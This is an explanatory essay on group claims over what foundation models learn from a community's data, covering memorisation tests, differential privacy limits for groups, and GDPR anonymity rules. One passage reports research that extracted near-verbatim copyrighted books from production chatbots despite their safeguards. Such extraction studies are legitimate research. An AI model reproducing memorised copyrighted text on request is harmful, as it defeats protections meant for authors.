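# Collective Claims over What AI Models Learn from a Group's Data

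## What it means for a group to claim what a model has learned

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and people use for many tasks, such as answering questions or transcribing speech. The data come from people, but much of what the model learns from them does not belong to any one person, such as how a language sounds, how a country's newspapers frame a story, or how nurses write up a shift. A collective claim over such learning is a demand that a group makes as a group, and people disagree about when such a demand is legitimate.

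OpenAI trained its speech recognition model Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours (about 0.2 percent) in Māori, according to Context's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages*. Whisper can transcribe Māori, though roughly. Māori speakers argue that they should have had a say. If nobody can recover any speaker's recording from the model, do they still have a claim, and if so, to what?

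### How a corpus turns into weights

A model of this sort consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and code that uses them to make predictions. The weights start out close to random, and pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, adjusts them until the predictions become good. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of predicting the missing last word in "Instead of turning left, she turned ___".

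The model gives every candidate word a probability. If the sentence in the corpus ends in "right" and the model gave that word a probability of 1%, its error is usually measured as −log₂(0.01), or about 6.6 bits. With a probability of 50%, the error would have been one bit. The training algorithm works out whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would have reduced the error, and shifts the weight a little in that direction. Then it moves to the next piece of text. A speech model is trained in the same way, but it predicts the words of a transcript from a clip of audio.

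According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pretraining exposes a model to billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. Each weight is the net result of an enormous number of small changes, and developers then refine the model in further stages. Nobody can point to the weight that holds a particular sentence the way they can point to a row in a spreadsheet.

### Records, memorised text and learned patterns

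A stored record is an item kept in retrievable form outside the model's weights, such as an audio file in the training corpus or an entry in a database that the developer connects to the model. Deleting the file after training does not change the weights.

Memorised text is a passage that a model can reproduce word for word, or nearly so, from its weights alone. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) describes how researchers have prompted large language models to output verbatim passages of their training text, and image generators to produce near-exact copies of training images. OpenAI states that its models do not keep copies of their training data. This is right in the sense that the weights contain no stored records, but it doesn't mean the text can't be recovered.

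A learned pattern is a regularity that a model acquires from many examples together and that nobody can trace to one person's record. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a model that has seen enough English Romantic poetry to write new verse in that style. The style does not belong to any single poem. Grammar works the same way. A language model learns the rule that turns "jump" into "jumped", but it has to memorise that "go" becomes "went". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) uses this contrast to separate rules from facts. Although the model has memorised "went" in the technical sense, it counts as a pattern for a group's claim, because the model learned it from millions of sentences by millions of people and no individual could say that the model is holding something of theirs.

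How would anyone tell memorised text from a pattern in practice? Getting a model to output a sentence isn't enough, because a clever prompt can make a model output almost anything, and because a model may produce a correct sum it has never seen. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, define memorisation by compression instead. They take a passage x and compare the model under test with a reference model, usually a larger one that its developers trained on a much wider body of text. The reference stands in for general knowledge of the language. Whatever advantage the tested model has over it in predicting x counts as unintended memorisation:

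memorised bits in x = max(0, log₂ p_tested(x) − log₂ p_reference(x))

If the reference model needs 60 bits to encode a sentence and the tested model needs 45, the tested model has memorised 15 bits of it. Everything the two models share counts as generalisation.

Morris and colleagues trained GPT-type models on random strings, where there is nothing general to learn, and found that the models can hold about 3.6 bits per weight. On real text, their models memorised until they reached that capacity, then memorised less about each passage as they began learning reusable patterns. They cite a recent model with 8 billion weights and a corpus of 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). If the 3.6-bit figure, which comes from models of at most 1.5 billion weights, carries over, that model has room for about one bit per 520 tokens. That is too little to hold most of its corpus verbatim, although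 passages that recur many times may still be memorised.

Under this definition, the reference model has also learned from the wider body of text. If that text includes the group's speech or writing, both models learn the group's grammar, idiom and habits of phrase, and these cancel out when the models are compared. A model can therefore score zero on unintended memorisation while having learned everything that the group is concerned about. The measure detects what a model holds about particular passages, as intended, but a good score has little bearing on a collective claim.

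The three categories describe what people can show about a model, not separate parts inside it. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* acknowledges that the field lacks an account of what these models store and where. For now, if a court asks to see the part of a model that came from a group's data, nobody can produce it.

### What a group can ask for

A collective claim is a demand for control, benefit or accountability made by a group, or by someone acting for it. The claim belongs to the group as a whole and is not a sum of its members' separate rights. Control means the power to permit, refuse or set conditions. Benefit means payment, or something in kind such as free access to the model. Accountability means the right to know what a developer did with the group's data, to object, and to get an answer.

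Others group these claims a little differently. *Toward Associational Data Rights* (Cochrane, Prewitt and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief for the Institute for Family Studies, lists privacy, control and fair value as the interests of the people who together produce data. In *Developing a Framework for Collective Data Rights* (2024), Jeni Tennison, founder of the campaign Connected by Data, sorts collective rights into control before a system goes into use, redress afterwards, and transparency throughout. She was looking mainly at harm, so a share of the proceeds is not one of her headings. Control, benefit and accountability cover both lists, with privacy falling mostly under control.

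Why can't a group get all this by having each member complain? The reason differs for each of the three.

Separate refusals by a group's members do not amount to a refusal by the group unless everyone refuses. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026), which studies how people might ask developers to remove their data from trained models, imagines participants in a medical study who do not know one another and so decide alone. It also imagines a guild of romance novelists whose members defer to the guild on whether to ask. The guild can bind its whole membership, but it is still deciding about its members' own books. A claim over a learned pattern goes further, because it also covers what a model learns from people who did not refuse. If a thousand of two thousand recorded speakers of a language withdraw their recordings, a developer may well learn the language from the rest,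 and the model will then transcribe all two thousand. Peter-Lucas Jones, who runs the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media, made a claim on behalf of the group when he told Context that "it is up to Māori to decide whether Siri should speak Māori".

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to pay 1.5 billion dollars to settle with a class of authors, or about 3,000 dollars per work for roughly 480,000 works. The court gave final approval in July 2026. The total consists of individual claims added together. The dispute concerned pirated copies, each payment is for a particular work, and nobody receives anything for what a model learned about English prose from the books as a whole.

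*Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) points out that one person's brain recording cannot support an AI system, while tens of thousands together can support a valuable commercial one. If v(N) is the value of a model trained on the recordings of everyone in a group N, then person i's marginal contribution is v(N) − v(N without i), the value lost when only that person's recording is removed. In a group of 50,000, this is close to zero for everyone, and the sum of all 50,000 contributions is typically close to zero too. Yet without the recordings there would be no model. A rule that paid each person for their marginal contribution would pay out almost nothing, however much the company earned, so only a claim on behalf of the whole group can cover the value the group created.

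Accountability fails at the individual level mainly because one person can't see the problem. In OpenAI's tests of Whisper, published in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), the best version made 38.5 word errors per hundred words of Māori on one standard test set, compared with 4.2 for English. A Māori speaker with a garbled transcript can't tell whether the microphone, the accent or the model is at fault. Someone has to test many speakers and compare languages to find the difference. The same problem has begun to arise in law. *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026) observes that some injuries from AI can be shown only in a group's statistics, and that others do substantial collective harm without giving any individual a case to bring.

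A serious objection to these claims is that people constantly learn languages, styles and trades from one another without asking permission. OpenAI compares its models to a teacher who has studied widely and explains ideas without reciting the sources. If the comparison holds, a group has no more right to control a model's grasp of its language than to control a foreigner's. The objection is strongest against claims to control, particularly when a group wants to treat a language as property. It is weaker against claims to accountability, since we expect teachers to answer for teaching badly. Its force against claims to benefit depends on whether a model's scale and profits make a moral difference, and the comparison assumes they do not.

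Tennison, who favours collective rights, asks whether they might undermine individual rights or create unjust collectivities. A Māori speaker with a hearing impairment might want the best transcription available from anyone who will supply it, and a group's refusal would affect that person too. Jones thinks generative AI can help revive Indigenous languages, but he was concerned that an outside organisation had released the model.

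### Seven checks on a claim

A regulator, court, community body or developer judging a claim can work through it by asking seven questions.

1. Can anyone recover records from the model? If so, some of the people affected have ordinary personal complaints, and the case may not need a collective claim. Developers can reduce the chance of recovery, for example with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the trained model.
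2. Do individual rights already cover the matter? OpenAI accepts objections from individuals, and asks them for such details as their names, web addresses and specific model outputs. That procedure works for a person whose address turns up in an answer. It doesn't work for a language.
3. Who is the group, and who may speak for it? Many Māori do not speak the language, and some people who speak it are not Māori. One interviewee in The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* describes information about a whānau, hapū or iwi (an extended family, a clan or a tribe) as "inherently collective", which still leaves open which of those bodies should decide.
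4. On what ground does the group claim? Cochrane and colleagues argue from production: people generate data together, so they should govern it together. Others argue from self-determination. Hill (2026), in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge*, reports the view of the technologist Amber Craig that data is a living treasure for people to steward rather than own. These grounds support different demands, and an argument for stewardship may not lead to a price at all.
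5. Did the group's data shape the behaviour in question? Presence in the corpus doesn't prove it. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) warns against mistaking evidence that an item was in a dataset for evidence that a model reproduces it, or that the developer lacked permission, and treats each of these as a claim that needs its own support.
6. What is the contribution worth? The answer depends on whether one values each member's data alone or the whole group's together, and on what the developer could have used in its place.
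7. Which remedy fits? Candidates include payment, a licence, disclosure, a seat in governance, and the removal of data or of a capability.

A claim doesn't have to pass all seven checks. Failing one weakens some claims but not others, and much confusion comes from treating a single failure as decisive.

If a developer proves that nobody can extract recordings from its speech model, that defeats a complaint about leaked recordings. It doesn't settle whether the speakers should have had a veto over the model, because that demand never depended on extraction. If careful tests find that the group's data made no difference to how the model behaves, perhaps because the developer had plenty of similar material from elsewhere, a demand for payment for the group's contribution looks weak. A demand for accountability may still stand, since a model can treat a group badly without having learned anything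 from it. For example, in one of Tennison's scenarios, a police force sends patrols to neighbourhoods based on anonymised crime statistics, and the residents bear the consequences although none of them is legally a subject of the data.

Paying a group or getting its permission requires knowing who represents it, so both stall until that is settled. A regulator could require developers to publish what they trained on without waiting for an answer. According to a post reproduced in The Open University's *Cultural Case Study*, the Whisper paper did not say where the Māori audio came from. That information would have been useful to anyone who might represent Māori speakers.

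A low valuation weakens a group's claim for money but hardly affects its claim for control. Te Hiku Media has turned down offers from several companies that wanted to commercialise its data, so price was evidently not its main concern. Practical limits on remedies weaken a claim for control more than a claim for money. If a developer cannot remove a language from a finished model without retraining it, a demand for removal becomes expensive and perhaps disproportionate, but the group can still ask for terms on the next model and a share in the current one.

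## Checking whether a model holds records or only patterns

An experiment can do much to settle whether anyone can recover records from a model. A tester gives the model the opening of a passage from its training data and checks whether it continues word for word. If it does, the model has memorised the text, and whoever wrote the passage may have a complaint of their own. If it doesn't, developers tend to treat the matter as closed, but it is still open for a group whose language or style the model has learned. By design, the theory behind the strongest privacy guarantees allows a model to learn such shared patterns.

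### Continuing a passage word for word

The usual test uses passages of 100 tokens. The tester gives the model the first 50, generates the next 50 by taking the most probable token each time, and counts a success only if all 50 match the original. Chance rarely explains a match of that length. Even a model that gives every correct token a probability of 90%, which is very high for ordinary prose, has only about a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰) of matching all 50.

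Deployed models usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so one attempt can miss text that the next would produce. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, got round this by calculating the probability of the exact continuation:

p = Pr(token 51 | tokens 1–50) × Pr(token 52 | tokens 1–51) × … × Pr(token 100 | tokens 1–99)

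They counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, or one expected success in a thousand tries. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because a model has to average a probability of about 87% per token over the fifty tokens to reach it. They moved this window through each book ten characters at a time and measured coverage, the share of the book's characters that fell within at least one extracted continuation.

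To check that a match comes from memory and not from a general sense of how sentences go, Cooper and colleagues ran the same test on books that a model could not have seen. One model was Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta trained on Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books. For a novel published after Meta had finished collecting data, the model's chance of reproducing any given passage was below a ten-trillionth of one percent, apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations. Llama 3.1 70B has surely learned a good deal about how popular novels read, but that knowledge does not show up in the test.

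### How much of a book a model can hold

Cooper and colleagues tested 200 books on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books. Llama 3.1 70B was the main exception, with coverage of about 96% for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and 49% for *The Alchemist*. Two models of similar size from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba covered about 4% and 6% of *The Alchemist*. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta, coverage stayed below 0.4%.

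A low average rate of memorisation can hide the fact that a model has memorised particular books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but almost all of *1984*. When the researchers prompted it with the first few words of *Harry Potter*, it wrote out a near-exact copy of the whole book.

Commercial systems have safeguards against output of this kind. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of these systems in August and September 2025 and recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter* nearly verbatim from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They used different settings for each system, so the percentages can't be used to rank the companies. They tried eleven books still in copyright, and most attempts recovered 10% or less, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced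 almost the entire text of two of the books. Developers have since replaced all four models, and the results may not hold for their successors.

These findings mostly support individual claims. Memorisation varies by model and by book, and can differ between two books by the same author. Cooper and colleagues conclude that class actions are poorly suited to such claims because class members would not share a common injury.

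A group may be the natural claimant when a model memorises text that nobody in particular wrote. Models are more likely to memorise repeated text, and the texts that many websites repeat often have no particular author. Microsoft's Phi 4 was not trained on whole copyrighted books, but it still completed passages from the King James Bible that appeared in one of the test books. A people's proverbs, prayers and songs circulate in the same way. If a model can recite a ceremonial text that a community restricts, there may be no author to object, but the community can point to specific words in the output, which is far more than it can do for grammar or style.

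A community body could run the test on its own material. It would need the texts, access to a version of the model that continues whatever text it receives and, ideally, the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. It should also test comparable texts that have never been online. If the model continues those just as well, it has learned the genre rather than the specific passages.

A test that finds no memorisation is weaker evidence than one that finds some, because longer prompts can reveal more memorised text. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* when prompted with 50-token passage openings, and nearly 80% with 800-token openings. A developer who reports no memorisation should therefore say how long the openings were and how the testers chose the passages.

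### A limit set in advance

Testing a trained model can reveal only what the tester looks for. Differential privacy instead limits, before training starts, how much any one record can affect the result. *The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011) describes it as a promise to each person who supplies data that allowing its use in a study will not affect them, whatever else anyone knows or publishes. The person is protected because the study would have come out nearly the same without their data.

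To state this precisely, let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits how far the two probabilities can differ. At ε = 0, the record makes no difference apart from δ. At ε = 2, including the record can make a result at most e², or about 7.4, times as likely. This limit grows exponentially, reaching about 22,000 at ε = 10. Dwork calls the choice of ε a social question, since a larger ε allows less noise, which gives more accurate results but less protection.

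Lecture slides from OpenDP, an open-source privacy project, describe δ (delta) as roughly the probability that the ε guarantee fails. They give the example of a procedure that publishes one of n records at random, which satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n. Because that procedure still exposes someone's record, δ has to be far smaller than 1/n.

Differential privacy also limits how well anyone can tell whether a given record was in the training data. At ε = 2, a method that wrongly flags 1% of the records that were not in the data can correctly flag at most about 7.4% of those that were.

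To train a language model this way, developers compute separately how each passage would change the weights and shrink any change that exceeds a fixed size. They then add up the changes from a large batch, add random noise, and update the weights. The size limit keeps any one passage's effect small enough for the noise to hide. A pattern that recurs across thousands of passages changes the weights in the same direction each time, so its combined effect is larger than the noise.

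### VaultGemma

Google used differential privacy for an entire pretraining run. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes the resulting model, which has 1 billion weights and was trained on 13 trillion tokens of mostly English text. The privacy guarantee has ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and it applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google prompted the model with 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it reproduced the next 50. It found no memorisation, even when it allowed 10% of the tokens to differ. Every earlier Gemma model, trained without the guarantee, showed some memorisation.

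The protection reduced VaultGemma's performance. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, it scored 11.24, while Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size, scored 39.75. Across the benchmarks Google used, VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models did roughly five years earlier.

Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, doubted that a random sample was a fair test, because most passages in a web corpus occur once and models seldom memorise those. They instead tested the models on about 14,500 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, while the larger Gemma 2 2B completed 10.9%. They could not check which passages were in Google's corpus. These results do not contradict Google's guarantee, which treats every repeat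 of a passage as a separate record.

Sinha and McKenna (2025) write in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, that VaultGemma essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in only one training sequence, but can generally supply a fact if many sequences contain information about it. Almost everything a group might claim as its own is the kind of information that appears in many sequences.

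### From one sequence to a community's documents

The guarantee for one record implies a weaker one for several. Suppose that a group contributed k sequences, and remove them one at a time, so that each dataset differs from the previous one by a single record. Applying the definition at the first step gives a factor of e^ε and an addition of δ. At the second step the factor becomes e^(2ε), and the new δ arrives multiplied by e^ε. After k steps the factor is e^(kε) and the additions come to

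δ × (1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε))

Each of the k terms in the bracket is at most e^((k−1)ε), so the whole is at most k × e^((k−1)ε) × δ. The group's guarantee is therefore (kε, k·e^((k−1)ε)·δ). Theorists call this the group privacy bound, but it is unrelated to the moral idea that a community has an interest in what others infer about it.

For VaultGemma the bound weakens very quickly:

| Sequences from the group (k) | Group ε | Group δ |
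|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.00000000011 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.0000016 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.07 |
| 11 | 22 | 0.59 |
| 12 | 24 | 4.7 |

A probability can't exceed 1, so once δ passes 1 the inequality holds for any procedure, including one that publishes the data. The protection is already weak at k = 10, where the group's data could make some results about 485 million times as likely. Twelve sequences hold around 12,000 tokens, perhaps 9,000 words of English, so a single prolific blogger could have written enough to make the guarantee meaningless, and a community with thousands of documents has far more text than that.

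Tighter calculations can extend the guarantee to somewhat larger groups. *Errata to the Complexity of Differential Privacy* (Vadhan, 2017) notes a variant that replaces the factor k with 1/(e^ε − 1), so δ passes 1 at thirteen sequences instead of twelve. *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling* (Ganesh, 2024) shows how to compute the group guarantee directly for this type of training, without the generic conversion. A direct calculation might well extend VaultGemma's protection beyond a dozen sequences, but it is very unlikely to extend it to thousands, because the noise stays the same while the group's combined effect on the weights grows.

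None of this is evidence of a leak. When the bound is empty, the model may have learned nothing from the community or may have learned its language thoroughly, and someone has to test the model to find out which. But the arithmetic does mean that a developer can't cite differential privacy as proof that the model took nothing from the group.

In principle, a developer could extend the guarantee to the whole group by treating all of the community's documents as one record. The trained model would then come out nearly the same with or without them, so it could learn the language only from other people's data. This might be a decent technical substitute for a veto for a community that wants to refuse. But if a community wants good speech recognition, the guarantee would keep the model from learning what it needs from the community's recordings and texts.

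### Whether small groups lose out first

If a private model can learn little from one sequence but much more from many, learning must start at some number in between. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, looked for that number using invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. They repeated each fact between 1 and 60 times in every pass through the data and made 15 passes. Without privacy, GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all. At ε = 13 and below, the model learned none of the facts.

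Those counts won't carry over to VaultGemma, which learned a great deal at ε = 2 because Google averaged the noise over batches of about 518,000 sequences, which no small experiment can do. The direction of the effect probably will. Ramesh and colleagues had VaultGemma write encyclopedia articles on scientific topics and used software to check each claim against the real Wikipedia article. The Wikipedia articles supported about 39.5% of its claims, compared with 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B, which learned from the same mixture of data but is twice the size. GPT-2 XL, released before any of those Wikipedia articles existed, scored 39.1%.

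They also found that a privately trained model produces false statements about what it failed to learn, because the noise spreads probability over more candidate words. Such a model could invent customs and place names for a small community. A complaint about this would concern accountability, and proof that the model memorised nothing would not answer it.

In theory, small groups' patterns should disappear first, because differential privacy adds the same noise for everyone and a group with fewer documents has less signal to offset it. According to a University of Washington lecture slide, differential privacy hides small groups' contributions by design, and the resulting risk of excluding minorities is a very hard problem.

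The evidence is less consistent than the theory. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) compares methods for generating synthetic tables of personal data from real ones. Fitting a separate model to each group under strict privacy lowered quality, to the minority's disadvantage when the groups differed in size. With another method, privacy made no visible difference. A third method's results were more uneven at loose privacy settings than at strict ones because of a quirk in its stopping rule.

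*How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) reports that private training reduced stereotyping as measured by the probabilities models assign to sentences, but did not consistently reduce it in the text they wrote or their answers to questions. Stereotyping also differs from loss, since a model could absorb fewer stereotypes about a minority and still understand its dialect worse.

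None of these experiments trains a model privately on a minority language and checks how much of it survives, which is the test a group would most want to see. Such a model might speak the language passably but retain very little about its speakers, because the losses would probably be uneven even within one group's data. Common words and grammar recur thousands of times even in a modest corpus. Local history, specialist vocabulary and the names of small places recur far less often, so noise would probably obscure these rarer details first.

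### Why learning about a population doesn't count as a breach

The inventors of differential privacy deliberately left groups unprotected, so this is not a flaw that better mathematics could repair. *Differential Privacy*, the paper in which Dwork introduced the term, starts from a goal that the statistician Tore Dalenius set in 1977: a database should let nobody learn anything about a person that they could not have learned without it. Dwork proved that no useful database can meet this goal, and that even people whose data are not in the database are at risk.

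Dwork's later tutorial gives the example of Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums go up after a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer. This happens whether or not she took part, because the insurer needs only the finding and the knowledge that she smokes. Mary also benefits, since she joins a programme to quit because of the finding. The harm to her comes from the study's conclusion, while differential privacy protects only against harm from participating, and a definition that also forbade the conclusion would forbid the study.

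Suppose that Mary speaks a minority language and has never recorded it for anyone. A company trains a speech model on other speakers, and the model can then transcribe Mary's conversations. By the same reasoning, nobody has breached Mary's privacy, and that is a fair use of the word. But Dwork says outright that the smoking finding harms Mary. The theory separates this harm from the harm of taking part so that it can measure the harm of taking part. It doesn't address whether the harm from the finding is acceptable or who should have had a say in it. The answer seems easy for smoking, because the knowledge saves lives and nobody could reasonably claim a veto over it. A commercial product built on a few thousand people's speech is a harder case, and the parable doesn't help much with it.

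A panel of privacy experts drew the same boundary in 2024. Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues (2025), in *A consensus privacy metrics framework for synthetic data*, asked them to score statements about measuring privacy in artificial datasets. One was that a disclosure measure should cover only people whose records are in the data, and that penalising accurate predictions about anyone else "requires a broader ethical framework". At least three quarters of the panel gave it 5 out of 5. The panel also endorsed subtracting whatever an attacker could infer about non-members, leaving only the extra risk of being in the data. Morris and colleagues' reference model serves the same purpose in measuring memorisation. Both methods subtract what a group has in common as part of this baseline.

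The panel reasoned that disclosure measures are not designed to capture harm from general knowledge and can't do so. Pilgram and colleagues acknowledge that releasing and analysing data can harm people who are not in it. They recruited thirteen specialists for their technical knowledge of privacy metrics, and left out patients' representatives and members of ethics committees because the questions were technical. A developer can properly cite this panel for the view that inference about outsiders doesn't belong in a privacy score, but not as evidence that such inference is harmless, since the panel left that question to others.

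## Checking what individual rights already cover

The privacy experts whom Pilgram and colleagues surveyed left it to others to judge the harm of learning about people outside a dataset. A lawyer handling a complaint about that harm would first check whether existing individual rights cover it, starting with data protection and then copyright. If one of those rights does, any member of the group can use it without settling who speaks for everyone. If none does, the group needs another basis for its claim. European regulators and courts have done much of the work on how these rights apply to trained models.

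### Who counts as identifiable

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to personal data, which Article 4(1) defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". New Zealand's Privacy Act also protects information about an identifiable individual, so much the same initial test would apply to a Māori speaker's data.

Under Recital 26, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, the regulation does not cover anonymous information. To decide whether someone is identifiable, a regulator has to consider every means of identification that the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to use the data) or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology.

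Personal data and memorised text are different categories. Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that completes "The last name of the president of the USA is" with "Trump". The model could have learned this from many documents without copying any of them, but it is still information about an identifiable person. A model can also memorise text that relates to no living person, such as the King James Bible.

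Patterns about a group usually fall outside the definition, because nobody can trace them back to a person. If speakers of a dialect drop certain vowels, that is information about the dialect. Very small groups are an exception. If a language has four remaining speakers in one village, any statement about how they talk is about four people whom their neighbours can name, and each speaker could probably complain. This protection disappears as the group grows, even though a developer may be learning just as much about its members.

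Article 9 of the GDPR sets stricter rules for sensitive data, including data that reveals ethnic origin. Recordings in a minority language may well reveal it. In 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that one sensitive item brings a whole collection under the stricter rules if the data are collected together and cannot be separated. A developer that scrapes such recordings could therefore face serious legal trouble. However, the rules protect only the people in the recordings, not everyone who shares their origin.

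### When a model counts as anonymous

Developers who trained on personal data often argue that the finished model contains none. In September 2024 Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, whether that is always so. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) answers that it is not, and that regulators have to decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if both of these likelihoods are insignificant for every person whose data went into training:

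- that someone extracts the person's data directly from the model
- that someone obtains it from the model's answers, on purpose or by accident

This is much stricter than requiring a low average rate of memorisation, since a model that has memorised almost nothing could still reveal one person's medical history. The EDPB also warns that passing a test against known attacks is evidence only of resistance to those attacks. Regulators may expect more testing of a model that anyone can download than of one that only a company's employees can use.

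Differential privacy counts in a developer's favour, but the EDPB does not set a numerical threshold for "insignificant". Even a guarantee as strong as VaultGemma's leaves a small chance that someone can tell whose records were in the training data. Regulators have to judge whether that chance is insignificant, and they might reasonably decide differently for a web crawl than for a psychiatric hospital's files. The developer also has to document its measures. If a regulator can't confirm from the documents that they were effective, it may find a breach of the duty to demonstrate compliance, regardless of what the model contains.

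Like differential privacy, the EDPB's anonymity test covers only people whose data went into training. The EDPB notes that developers often design models to draw conclusions about other people, but it does not count those conclusions against a model's anonymity. Mary, who speaks a minority language and has never recorded it for anyone, gains data rights only when someone uses the model on her. A company that transcribes her conversations is processing her personal data, so she can ask what it holds and perhaps object. She can't use those rights to challenge how the model learned her language.

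The EDPB also considers cases where a developer trained a model unlawfully, for instance by using recordings without any legal basis, but the finished model is anonymous. Regulators can act on the original breach. But if running the model involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, and the earlier breach does not make that operation unlawful. This may be the most important part of the opinion for a group, because data protection law does not cover a model that holds only the patterns of the group's language, even if a company took every recording illegally.

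### Scholars who dispute that models are anonymous

Nolte and colleagues think developers and some regulators accept too easily that models are anonymous. They argue that if someone can retrieve personal data from a language model by reasonable means, the model itself is personal data, and anyone who hosts, shares or downloads it needs a legal basis. They draw on a 2018 argument by Michael Veale, Reuben Binns and Lilian Edwards that some models resemble pseudonymised data, meaning records with codes in place of names.

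Hamburg's data protection commissioner and the Danish regulator take the view that a trained model is not personal data. According to Nolte and colleagues, the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt agree. The Danish regulator compares a model to a statistical report, which is not personal data if it contains only aggregate results. Hamburg's commissioner argues that training turns text into abstract probabilities and that the model learns only how tokens go together.

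Nolte and colleagues reply that the format of the data doesn't matter, since nobody can read an MP3 file by eye either. Inaccurate information about someone can still be personal data, and their experiment shows that researchers can find and edit facts about a person inside a model. Their best reply seems to be that a model, unlike a statistical report, will answer questions about a named person.

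Still, the Danish comparison describes learned patterns fairly well. What a model has learned about a dialect's vowels is much like a published average, and the replies don't change that. Nolte and colleagues suggest at one point that even weights linked to frequent phrases may be personal data, but they don't explain whom a frequent phrase would identify.

If their view prevails, a group might still gain some leverage. A member whose details are in the model could challenge the developer's right to distribute it, and the developer can't distribute the patterns without the details. But the leverage would last only until the developer removed that member's details.

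### Personal data for one organisation and not for another

A developer may also argue that its training data was not personal data in its hands. The Court of Justice dealt with a similar argument in *EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, had invited comments from former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes in place of names. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees privacy in EU institutions, that the SRB had not told them about this.

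*The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the EU on a case involving the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency, explains that coded data may not be personal data for a recipient who has no means of identifying the people behind the codes. The SRB still had to tell people that it would pass their comments on, because that duty depends on what the collector knows when it collects the data. The Court also held that an opinion is necessarily closely linked to the person who expresses it.

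A hospital might replace nurses' names with codes and give their shift notes to a model developer who can't reverse the codes. The hospital has to tell the nurses who will receive the notes. But if the content of the notes doesn't identify anyone, the developer may hold no personal data, and the nurses would then have no data protection rights against it. This makes it easier to keep a training corpus, as well as the model, outside data protection law.

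In November 2025 the European Commission proposed going further in its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws that would add to Article 4(1) of the GDPR that information is not personal data for one organisation merely because another could identify the person. The EDPB and the EDPS objected that a definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not", according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. In a spring 2026 note, the presidency of the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, left the change out of the compromise text because most delegations opposed it.

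The Council of the EU announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the position keeps the existing definition of personal data but would allow developers to train AI on sensitive data under new safeguards. Talks between the institutions can begin only once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, which it had not done when White wrote on 22 October. For a group, the rules on sensitive data may matter more than the definition, since they affect how freely developers can use recordings that reveal ethnic origin. With or without a change to the definition, the law protects only people who can be identified.

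### Asking a developer to erase data from the weights

Article 17 of the GDPR lets people demand that a controller erase their data in certain circumstances, for example if they withdraw their consent or if the controller never had a legal basis for processing it. A controller can easily delete a file from the training corpus, but the request is much harder to carry out if the model's weights also hold the person's data.

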